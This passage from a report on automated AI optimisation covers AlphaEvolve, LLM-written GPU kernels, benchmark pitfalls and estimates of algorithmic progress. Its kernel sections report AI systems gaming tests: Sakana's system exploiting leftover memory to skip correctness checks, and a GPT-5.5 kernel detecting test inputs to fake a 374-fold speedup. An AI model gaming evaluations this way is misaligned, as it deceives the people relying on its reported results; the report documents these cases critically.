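The algorithm also uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so on a matrix of ordinary numbers it would take more multiplications than Strassen's method. Within weeks, Dumas and Pernet removed this problem in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) by converting the algorithm into a version that uses only fractions. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (March 2026) presents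 a further version.

Other mathematicians can check these algorithms by multiplying them out, so this is the most certain of AlphaEvolve's results. It has had little effect on the cost of AI so far. Going from 49 to 48 saves 2% of the multiplications each time a program divides a matrix into blocks, and the extra additions and memory traffic can easily cancel that saving. AlphaEvolve's reported saving in Gemini's training came from a different change, which did not alter the mathematics of the multiplication.

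### What AlphaEvolve did for Google's computing

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Baseline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for dividing up matrix multiplications in a kernel that trains Gemini | A rule by Google's own experts | Kernel 23% faster on average, Gemini's training time down 1% |
| FlashAttention kernel for running a model on GPUs | Code that the compiler had already optimized | Kernel 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster |
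| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | The rule Google was using | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Circuit code that engineers had already optimized | Fewer bits, with no figure for the saving |

**The training kernel.** A chip's fast memory can't hold two large matrices at once, so the kernel divides the multiplication into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip. Google collected the shapes that its engineers actually used, let AlphaEvolve search for a rule on half of them, and tested the rule on the other half. The search took days. Novikov and colleagues say the same work used to take engineers months, while the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts it at weeks. ("What a faster component does to the cost of training a general model" explains how 23%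 became 1%.)

AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a widely used way to compute attention, by editing its compiler-generated code, which engineers rarely touch by hand. Google DeepMind's announcement reports a speedup of "up to" 32.5%, measured on one configuration of one model. Google uses that model to answer requests, so the speedup lowers the cost of running an AI model, not of training one.

**Scheduling.** A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve's rule tries to prevent this by giving each machine the score

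score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs two processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has four processors and 8 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has four processors and 40 gigabytes free, so m is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The job goes to A, which will have processors and memory left over in the same proportion as before. Google tested the rule in a simulator, then on recent data the search hadn't used, and finally measured the gain across all its data centres.

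AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in a matrix multiplication circuit for Google's TPUs, and TPU designers confirmed that removing them was safe. Novikov and colleagues report that Google's ordinary design software found the same improvement at a later stage. The edit shows that AlphaEvolve can work on circuit code, but it may not have improved the finished chip.

All four figures are Google's own measurements, which outsiders can't replicate without Google's workloads, chips and training code. The scheduling figure is the most convincing because Google measured it in daily use after testing on unseen data. The kernel result is the most relevant to the argument about a ban because a search without supervision beat the experts' rule on a live training task, though it saved just 1% of training time.

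### Later uses and the release on Google Cloud

*AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's May update, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, says it proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chip. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much the circuit saves or whether it is the same edit as in 2025. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had taken people months. It cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes by 20% and suggested compiler changes that shrank stored software by nearly 9%.

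Some customers report far larger gains in AI training than Google. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. The chemistry software company Schrödinger made both training and running its models of the forces between atoms roughly four times faster. Google's specialists had already spent years on Gemini's training code, and Google's 1% gain came from a single kernel. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that Klarna's search tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and could change the model's architecture. Klarna's code probably also had more room for improvement. If so, developers without a large team of experts have the most to gain from such an optimizer.

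These figures come from customers whom Google chose to feature, and the announcements don't describe the tests in enough detail for anyone to check the figures. Some customers, such as Oak Ridge National Laboratory, give no figure. The laboratory ran AlphaEvolve on its Frontier supercomputer to optimize GPU kernels, but reported only "an encouraging first step".

Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers from December 2025, as Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, and opened it to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026. Google runs the LLMs, the database and the part that builds prompts, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. The customer supplies the starting program and an evaluator, which can run on any computer, so the customer only has to send back scores. Google therefore handles the code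 its service produces but may not see the tests the customer runs on it.

### Open versions

People who don't want to use Google's service can download similar systems. OpenEvolve is an open reconstruction of AlphaEvolve, and ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is designed to need fewer attempts. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira et al., 2025) introduced a third system and compared it with the other two. All three used the freely available LLM Qwen3-Coder-30B, with the same budget for testing candidates and three runs per problem.

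CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of nine mathematical problems, OpenEvolve on two and ShinkaEvolve on one. This table gives the best of the three runs on five of these problems. The last column gives Google's published results for AlphaEvolve, which used different LLMs and an unknown budget.

| Problem | Better | CodeEvolve | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
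| Fit 26 circles into a square (total of the radii) | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.62450 | 2.61551 | 2.63586 |
| Fit 11 hexagons into a larger one (its side length) | Lower | 4.01377 | 4.20679 | 5.00000 | 3.93009 |
| Fit 12 hexagons into a larger one | Lower | 4.05198 | 4.00010 | 4.38608 | 3.94191 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.51642 | 1.57510 | 1.51556 | 1.50316 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.90114 | 0.86086 | 0.84646 | 0.96102 |

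The ranking of the open systems is uncertain because CodeEvolve's creators ran the comparison themselves and used only three runs, which is few for a random search. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is even rougher. Across all of Assumpção and colleagues' experiments, CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of the nine problems, but on the circles the margin was only 0.005%. AlphaEvolve was well ahead on the second autocorrelation inequality, a problem in mathematical analysis.

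The open systems are cheap to use on problems like these. CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's result on the 26-circle packing problem after about $6 of LLM use with Qwen, or about $35 with Google's Gemini 2.5 models. A small group can therefore run this kind of search on its own computers, without Google's cooperation.

### How much of the output is new

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, where the previous record was 592. Even small improvements are discoveries when experts have studied the problems for decades, but they don't show what the LLM contributed.

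In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied the searches themselves. They recorded 121 runs of OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and two other open systems, each lasting 100 rounds. The runs used five LLMs and covered six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest tasks. Another LLM sorted every edit into one or more of nine types, and people checked a sample of 200 edits.

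The most common edit was hyperparameter tuning, which here means changing the fixed numbers in a program. Edits that changed the program's structure or made it more efficient were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that a typical run added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier, and this share grew during the search in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of the copies may be trivial lines that turn up in any program, but the growth suggests that the searches were increasingly repeating earlier attempts.

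Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their numbers, using Bayesian optimization with 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the whole run. On one geometry problem, the full run reached a score of 0.521, while a tuned intermediate program reached 0.886. In these runs, the LLM's useful contribution was the structure it found early, and a conventional narrow optimizer could have done most of the rest with far fewer trials.

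The evolutionary part may not always be necessary either. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that much simpler methods can match these systems. But when the creators of AlphaEvolve and CodeEvolve tested their systems without evolution, the results were worse. Both findings could be right, since the benefit of evolution may depend on the problem and the LLM, but the creators had more reason to want their own designs to do well.

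It is also hard to tell discovery from recall. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote a group at Old Dominion University whose search rediscovered a 1990s formula for death rates in old age, "with no prior knowledge of that literature". The group may not have given AlphaEvolve the formula, but Gemini's training data very probably included it.

Pelleriti and colleagues did not study AlphaEvolve. It usually makes thousands of attempts, and its matrix-multiplication program was 15 edits from the original, while the best programs in the runs they studied were typically only four to six edits from theirs. Longer searches with better LLMs may find more new structure. Whether a faster kernel contains a new idea or well-tuned numbers hardly matters for AI costs, but it matters more for how long the gains can continue, because tuning can improve a program only so much.

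### The need for an automatic score

AlphaEvolve works only on problems for which someone can write an automatic evaluator, which Novikov and colleagues call its main limitation. The evaluator must also need little enough computing to run thousands of times. AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate, so a search with 5,000 candidates could take 500,000 hours. Google can supply that much computing, but a search for better training methods still has to test them on small models, and results from Lion and ASI-Arch suggest that much of the gain may disappear in larger ones.

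The score also has to measure what people want. The programming contests in Pelleriti and colleagues' study used public tests to guide the search and private tests for the final result. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, improving their public scores in ways that didn't carry over to the private tests. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

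Google's engineers reduced this risk by restricting what AlphaEvolve could change. The tiling rule only sets tile sizes, so the kernel computes the same product whichever sizes are used. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that can already run the job. Edits to the attention code could have introduced errors, so AlphaEvolve's tests compared its output with the original code's on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

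Writing a good evaluator can take much longer than the search. Google DeepMind says it set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. A first version may be quick to write, but people often notice what they left out only when the search produces something useless.

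Some decisions in AI development have no such score, for example which research direction to pursue or whether an unexpected result is worth following up. AlphaEvolve can ask an LLM to grade qualities such as a program's simplicity, but Google hasn't optimized it for problems that depend mainly on such judgments. Kernels suit it much better, because a computer can time a kernel in seconds and compare its output with that of a slower program that engineers already trust.

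## Automated writing of GPU kernels

AlphaEvolve made a Gemini training kernel 23% faster by choosing better tile sizes. Many other groups now use programs to write or tune kernels, and some have claimed speedups of 10 or even 100 times. The largest claims were wrong, but smaller gains over good human-written code have held up.

### Why a calculation can run fast or slowly on the same chip

A GPU keeps most of its data in a large main memory beside the processor. The processor itself has a small amount of much faster memory. A kernel fetches data from main memory, does arithmetic on it and writes the results back. The chip can move data and calculate at the same time, so a well-written kernel takes about as long as the slower of the two:

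time ≈ the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory speed) and (operations ÷ arithmetic speed).

Suppose a network has to add a constant to each of 100 million numbers and then apply ReLU, which replaces every negative result with zero. Each number takes up two bytes, so the list is 200 megabytes. Each second, the chip can move 4 trillion bytes and do 50 trillion simple operations.

| | Read | Written | Total moved | Time |
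|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate kernels | 200 + 200 MB | 200 + 200 MB | 800 MB | 200 microseconds |
| One fused kernel | 200 MB | 200 MB | 400 MB | 100 microseconds |

The two separate kernels write the intermediate list to main memory and then read it back. The fused kernel does both operations on each number while it is still on the processor. Fusion halves the time here because the arithmetic takes only 4 microseconds and the rest is spent waiting for memory. It doesn't speed up a kernel whose arithmetic units are already busy.

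Tiling helps when a calculation uses the same data many times. When a kernel multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, each number contributes to 4,096 results, and a naive kernel fetches it from main memory every time. A kernel that computes the results in tiles of 128 × 128 can use each number 128 times per fetch, so it reads 1/128 as much data from main memory.

FlashAttention uses both methods. A simple attention kernel writes a huge grid of scores, one for each pair of text pieces, to main memory. *AVO* (2026) explains that FlashAttention instead works through the text in blocks, keeping only a running maximum and a running total, and can still compute the exact answer from them.

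*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's B200 chip, the latest version, FlashAttention-4, runs 1.3 times as fast as the kernel in NVIDIA's own library, cuDNN, and 2.7 times as fast as a kernel for the same calculation in Triton, a language that makes kernels easier to write. The guide also reports that FlashAttention-4 reaches 71% of the chip's theoretical peak, so no other kernel that does the same arithmetic at the same precision could be more than about 1.4 times as fast.

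Engineers have to repeat much of this work for each new chip. On NVIDIA's A100, the speed of main memory limited attention, while on the B200 the limit is arithmetic other than matrix multiplication. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the first FlashAttention appeared five years after the Transformer, the architecture behind today's LLMs. A version adapted to NVIDIA's Hopper chips came two years after their release.

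### Autotuning compilers

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, and an autotuning compiler tries many translations to find a fast one. TVM, which researchers at the University of Washington introduced in 2018, is a well-known example. Its users describe a calculation separately from its schedule, which sets the tile sizes, the order of the loops and what runs in parallel. People define the permitted schedules, and TVM searches them:

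1. It runs some schedules on the chip and records their times.
2. It trains a cost model, a small statistical model that predicts a schedule's speed from its features.
3. It uses the cost model to search a much larger number of schedules without running them.
4. It times the most promising ones, adds the results to the training data and repeats.

TVM's cost model serves the same purpose as the surrogate in Bayesian optimization. TVM is as narrow as a hyperparameter tuner because it searches only the set of schedules that people gave it. It could find good tile sizes for FlashAttention but could not have invented its running total.

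CompileIQ, a newer autotuner that NVIDIA released in 2026, uses evolutionary search to adjust internal compiler settings, such as the order of instructions. NVIDIA reports that Meta gained up to 15% on some kernels. That figure is the seller's best case, but it suggests that plainly narrow search can still find gains in code that engineers have already worked on.

### KernelBench

An LLM can write a kernel from scratch, so nobody has to define a list of schedules first. KernelBench, which Ouyang and colleagues released in February 2025, tests how well LLMs do this. Each of its 250 tasks starts from a program in PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to build neural networks. The LLM has to write a faster program that gives the same output.

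- Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication.
- Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, where fusion can help.
- Level 3 has 50 whole networks, such as the image classifier AlexNet.

The benchmark runs each new program on five random inputs and compares its output with PyTorch's. It then times both programs. The main measure is

fastₚ = (tasks where the new program is correct and more than p times as fast) ÷ (all tasks).

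Suppose an LLM attempts four tasks. Three of its programs are correct, with speedups of 2.5, 1.2 and 0.8, and the fourth has a speedup of 10 but gives wrong answers. Then fast₁ is 50% and fast₂ is 25%.

Ouyang and colleagues mostly compared the LLMs with PyTorch's "eager" mode, which runs one ready-made kernel after another. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, is usually a stronger baseline because it fuses operations automatically. With one attempt per task, the best LLMs of early 2025 beat eager mode on fewer than 20% of the tasks. They did much better when they could see error messages and timings and try again, which raised fast₁ on Level 2 from 36% to 72%.

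### Models trained to write kernels

Automatic timing also provides a reward for reinforcement learning, and several groups have used it to train LLMs specifically to write GPU kernels. Cognition AI's Kevin-32B learned to revise a kernel over several rounds of feedback. CUDA-L1 learned by comparing several versions of the same kernel. According to *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026), CUDA-L1's developers trained and tested it on the same KernelBench tasks, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would do on new ones.

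Dai and colleagues, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained their own system on 6,000 other tasks, many of which an LLM made by combining up to five PyTorch operations. They removed tasks that closely resembled KernelBench's. They started with ByteDance's general model Seed1.6 and let it write, test and time kernels for up to 150 turns per task during training. The reward was:

- −1 for an incorrect kernel
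- 1 for a correct one
- 2 for one more than 5% faster than eager mode
- 3 for one more than 5% faster than both eager mode and torch.compile.

This crude scale worked better than rewarding the speedup itself. Some tasks are far easier to speed up than others, so a reward based on raw speedup favours easy kernels. The trained model beat torch.compile on 97% of KernelBench tasks with the four-step scale, compared with 60% with the raw reward.

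| Model, with the same tools | Share of tasks faster than torch.compile | Average speedup of its correct kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6 before training | 27% | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | 1.46 |
| CUDA Agent | 97% | 2.11 |

Training for a single job therefore took a model from well behind a leading general model to well ahead of it. To guard against cheating, Dai and colleagues locked the testing scripts, blocked calls to PyTorch's ready-made functions and gave the model no web access. But they kept KernelBench's test on five random inputs, which later work found too easy to pass.

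### KernelEvolve at Meta

Meta uses a system called KernelEvolve to write kernels for the models that choose advertisements on its services. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a search in which an LLM, such as Claude 4.5, GPT-5 or one of Meta's own, writes candidate kernels. Each candidate's score is its speedup over PyTorch's compiled code, or zero if its output is wrong. Profiling tools identify why a kernel is slow, for example because it waits for memory, and the system adds this information to the LLM's next prompt.

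The resulting kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch baselines, with the highest figure coming from a single normalization operation on MTIA, Meta's own AI chip. For whole models, Meta's announcement *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports that one advertising model handled over 60% more requests on NVIDIA chips than with torch.compile and NVIDIA's libraries, and that another trained more than 25% faster on MTIA.

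These are large gains for code in commercial use, though outsiders can't check them. They also come from Meta's advertising models, which are unusual. These models use more than 200 operations just to prepare data, and few engineers outside the company have reason to write fast kernels for those operations. LLMs, by contrast, spend most of their computing on a few operations that experts across the industry have optimized for years.

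### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined general LLMs with evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs. The company claimed speedups "as high as 10–100x" over PyTorch, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025).

Outsiders soon tried and failed to reproduce the results. Dai and colleagues cite a post by a user who timed one kernel with a claimed 150× speedup and found it three times slower than the original. Sakana AI then admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, according to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

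A kernel can exploit memory in this way if the test runs the trusted program first and leaves that program's answer in memory. The new kernel requests space for its output, receives the same piece of memory and does no work. The test then finds the correct answer there and records a very short running time. This can happen without anyone intending it, as with EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic H59.

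### Weak baselines and loose tests

A speedup is the baseline's time divided by the new kernel's time, so a slow baseline produces a large speedup even when the new kernel is ordinary. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) tested how much this matters. By default, PyTorch multiplies 32-bit numbers on a chip's general arithmetic units. One line of code makes it round the numbers slightly and use the chip's dedicated matrix units, which can be up to eight times as fast. Practitioners routinely add this line, but KernelBench's baseline lacked it, so an LLM could get a big speedup by calling the same NVIDIA library as PyTorch with the faster setting.

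The correctness test had a similar weakness. All its random inputs were between 0 and 1, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that checked for the shape of the test data and returned matching inputs unchanged, which gave a reported 374-fold speedup. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests with negative, larger and smaller inputs, which catch this trick.

Seven leading LLMs each had five attempts at each task, and the fastest correct kernel counted. Under the original rules, the best model, GPT-5.5, had an average speedup of 1.43. With the fair baseline and the hidden tests, the speedup fell to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Nearly all of the drop on Level 2 came from the baseline, while on Level 1 the hidden tests also contributed substantially.

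Because of rounding, two correct programs rarely agree to the last digit, so a test has to allow small differences. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) points out that KernelBench allows a difference of 0.0001 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In one of its tasks, the largest number in the correct output is about 0.000004, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes a stricter test, with a tolerance of 0.0001 instead of 0.01 and 128 timed runs instead of 10. The extra runs improve the timing, but zeros would still pass on that task. The test needs a tolerance that shrinks with the size of the correct answer.

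However, the average of 0.88 understates how useful GPT-5.5 would be in practice. It beat the fair baseline on 52% of Level 1 tasks and 65% of Level 2 tasks, and an engineer can keep those kernels and use PyTorch for the rest. Zhang and colleagues also didn't let the LLMs see timings and revise their work, so the results don't apply to systems like CUDA Agent.

### From single kernels to whole models

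Newer benchmarks use harder comparisons. SOL-ExecBench measures kernels against the theoretical limits of the B200 chip. FastKernels (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares new kernels with those in the software companies use to run models, then tests the new kernels in complete models.

Oliaro and colleagues tested five systems that write GPU kernels on 11 models, including language models, image generators and an object detector. The systems worked for 6,900 hours in total. Four of them, all built on general coding agents, wrote kernels that were on average between 1.6 and 6.6 times as fast as the existing ones, depending on the system and the type of task. The fifth, Dr. Kernel, was the only one with an LLM specially trained to write kernels, and its kernels were slower on average than the existing ones.

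Most of these gains disappeared in complete models. Each system had two sets of winning kernels, and only 22 of the 110 combinations of kernels and models ran correctly without changes. Some kernels crashed when they received data of an unexpected shape. Others passed every test on their own but ruined the model's output. One image generator, for example, produced only textures. After Oliaro and colleagues removed the faulty kernels, whole models ran at an average of 0.96 to 1.25 times their original speed. The object detector ran up to 2.2 times as fast, but the language models stayed within 6% of their original speed.

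That pattern makes sense given where language models spend their time. NVIDIA estimates that matrix multiplications in the ordinary layers account for about 70% of the arithmetic in running an LLM, and attention for another 25%. Experts have already brought those kernels close to the limits of the chip. An agent can speed up the remaining operations several times over without making much difference to the total. ("What a faster component does to the cost of training a general model" gives the formula for this.)

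### Results against strong baselines

| System | What it sped up | Baseline | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompoundingKernel | 209 problems from SOL-ExecBench | The benchmark's reference code | 4.40 |
| CUDA Agent | KernelBench | torch.compile | 2.11 |
| KernelEvolve | One advertising model | torch.compile and NVIDIA's libraries | Over 1.6 |
| Best average in FastKernels | Whole models of several types | Kernels in commercial use | 1.25 |
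| KernelSeek | Attention on Hopper chips | Fastest available kernel | 1.10 |
| KernelSeek | Attention on Blackwell chips | Fastest available kernel | 1.07 |

The measurements are too different for an exact ranking, but the gains clearly shrink as the baselines get better. CompoundingKernel, an agent system (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), held first place on three of SOL-ExecBench's public leaderboards on 11 November 2026. It had no reference kernels to copy and ran more than a thousand agents at once. Qu and colleagues found that the rate of reliable timing measurements limited the search more than the number of agents did. If this is true of other systems, a company can't speed up the search just by running more LLMs, because it also needs more chips to test the kernels on.

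The KernelSeek result is the most impressive for general AI, though its gains are the smallest. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports that the system started with slow attention kernels and wrote replacements without using any of NVIDIA's kernel libraries. Its kernels beat the best human-written code by 7 to 10% on average, on an operation experts have worked on since 2022. But cuDNN was still faster for some common workloads on Blackwell, the newer chip.

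But those kernels only help to run a model. Training also needs a backward calculation to find the gradients. KernelSeek's attention kernels don't do this calculation, and KernelBench and FastKernels test only the forward one. There is therefore little public evidence on training. It includes Meta's 25% gain on one advertising model, AlphaEvolve's 1% gain on Gemini and Anthropic's internal test of its models on training code (covered in "Whether today's best optimizers count as narrow").

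Automated kernel writers may do more to help developers start using a new chip sooner than to make familiar chips run faster. Meta says that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize one kernel for one type of chip, and that KernelEvolve does it in hours. The system can also write kernels for Meta's MTIA chip, which no public LLM learned about in training, because engineers give it the chip's manuals. NVIDIA's advantage comes partly from the huge amount of well-tuned code written for its chips. If a program can produce most of that code for another chip within days, a developer who can't buy NVIDIA's products has less reason to give up. Export controls and other limits on the best-known chips would then hold back a prohibited project less than they do today.

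## What a faster component does to the cost of training a general model

Kernels that run several times as fast as the old ones often make a whole model only a few per cent faster, because each kernel accounts for only part of the running time. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967, and Amdahl's law converts the speedup of one component into the saving for a whole training run.

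### Amdahl's law and AlphaEvolve's 1%

Suppose a training run takes time T, and one component takes up a fraction f of it. If that component becomes s times as fast, its time falls from fT to fT/s, while everything else still takes (1 − f)T. The new total is

(1 − f)T + fT/s,

so the share of the original time saved is

f − f/s = f(1 − 1/s).

If a component takes 10% of a training run's time, making it twice as fast shortens the run by 5%, and making it 10,000 times as fast shortens the run by only about 10%.

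Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve made a kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, but they did not report f, the share of training time the kernel took. The formula gives an estimate of about 5%, because 1 − 1/s is 0.187 when s = 1.23, and f is 0.01 ÷ 0.187. If "23% faster" means that the kernel takes 23% less time, f is about 4%. The 1% is rounded, so the true share could be from about 3% to 8%. If f is 5%, even a kernel that took no time would have shortened Gemini's training by only about 5%.

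The same formula explains FastKernels' disappointing results for whole language models. This assumes that an LLM's running time divides in the same way as NVIDIA's estimate of its arithmetic, which is only roughly true because some operations spend most of their time waiting for memory.

| Component | Share of time (f) | Speedup (s) | Total time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications | 70% | 1.1 | 6.4% |
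| Attention | 25% | 1.1 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 5% | 6.6 | 4.2% |

A 10% speedup in matrix multiplication is worth more here than a 6.6-fold speedup in all the minor operations.

### Cheaper FLOP and fewer FLOP

The computing cost of a training run is

cost = FLOP needed × cost per FLOP.

The cost per FLOP is the price of using a chip for an hour divided by the number of FLOP it completes in that hour. Suppose a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, on chips that cost $2 an hour and average 40% of their peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Training takes 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. If better kernels raise the 40% to 44%, the cost falls to $12.6 million. If a better update rule instead reaches the same loss with 20% fewer FLOP, the cost falls to $11.1 million. Both improvements together reduce it to $10.1 million.

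| Optimizer | What it lowers | How |
|---|---|---|
| Chip placement and design | Cost per FLOP | Chips use less power or less silicon |
| Kernel writers and autotuning compilers | Cost per FLOP | Chips spend less time idle |
| Job scheduling | Cost per FLOP | Fewer machines stand partly empty |
| Hyperparameter tuning | FLOP needed | The model learns more from each step |
| Learned optimizers and searches for update rules | FLOP needed | Training takes fewer steps, though each may take longer |
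| Architecture search | FLOP needed | The network does less work for the same result |
| Searches for matrix-multiplication algorithms | Depends on how people count FLOP | The chip does fewer multiplications for the same product |

A faster matrix-multiplication algorithm can be classed as reducing the FLOP a training run needs or as making each FLOP cheaper, depending on how FLOP are counted. Counting the operations the chip performs, an algorithm like Strassen's lowers the FLOP needed. But researchers often estimate training compute as 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens, and a new multiplication algorithm changes neither number. By this estimate, the run uses as many FLOP as before and each one costs less. The choice of counting method would matter to a law that limits FLOP (see "Compute caps as a limit on what optimizers can deliver").

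FlashAttention is an algorithm, but it makes each FLOP cheaper, because it saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count. Architecture search can affect both the number of FLOP and the cost of each one, because a design that needs fewer FLOP may run slowly until someone writes good kernels for it.

Software can lower the cost per FLOP only so far. Better kernels can make a chip that already reaches 40% of its top speed at most 2.5 times as fast, and after that the developer needs a better or cheaper chip. Nobody knows of a similar limit on reducing the number of FLOP needed, except that some training is always necessary.

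The FLOP needed to reach a given capability have also fallen faster than the price per FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives estimates of about 1.3 times more FLOP per dollar each year from hardware, and about 3 times more performance per FLOP from algorithms. Together these would reduce the cost of reaching a given capability by about 74% a year. A developer can use a new training algorithm in its next run, whereas a new chip design has to be manufactured first.

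### Effective compute and the pace of algorithmic progress

Researchers call the second kind of improvement algorithmic progress. To combine it with growth in hardware, they use effective compute:

effective compute = physical FLOP × algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year.

If algorithms have become three times as efficient since the base year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It should produce a model about as good as one trained with three times as much compute using the base year's methods.

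The most widely used estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a standard formula for the loss:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Bigger models and more data both lower the loss, with diminishing returns. Ho and Besiroglu's team assumed that each weight and each piece of data became more effective by a fixed percentage a year, then found the percentages that best fitted the results. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency improved about 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate is commonly rounded to 3.

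If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient, though Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn that their dataset doesn't directly show a gain of that size. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, and they attribute 60 to 95% of the performance gains to the growth in compute and data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, produced a higher estimate of about 6 times a year. The group, from the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and placed 179 models on it. They then fitted

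capability = k × log(FLOP) + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained by the same recipe. They then measured how fast b rose among the leading models. It went up by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from a factor of 1 a year (no progress) to a factor of 50. Only three families of models had enough data to estimate k, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. The two older families gave factors of 5 and 4 a year, and Llama 3.1 gave 20. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. A factor of 4 or 5 therefore seems at least as reasonable as 6.

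In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a simpler measure, the time needed to train a model to the loss of OpenAI's GPT-2. They report that algorithmic progress cut this time 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Faster code also shortens training time, so this figure may include some reductions in the cost of each FLOP.

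Several of these estimates are similar, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three similar rates, including a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It argues that two of them describe training, while the third describes the cost of running models. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some assumptions could also change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

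"Algorithmic progress" may also be a misleading name. The usual methods of measuring it don't separate better algorithms from better training data, and Epoch AI thinks data may account for most of the gain. Patel and Han compared model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). The older dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newer ones came from scrapes of the whole internet, and some of their makers had trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han say that a naive reading of their results would credit most progress from 2019 to 2024 to data. A classifier that selects web pages is quite narrow, so narrow programs may save more by choosing data than by optimizing kernels.

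### How far the gains depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small Transformers and removed later improvements, such as better activation functions and update rules, to see how much more compute the models needed. Most single improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. After adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

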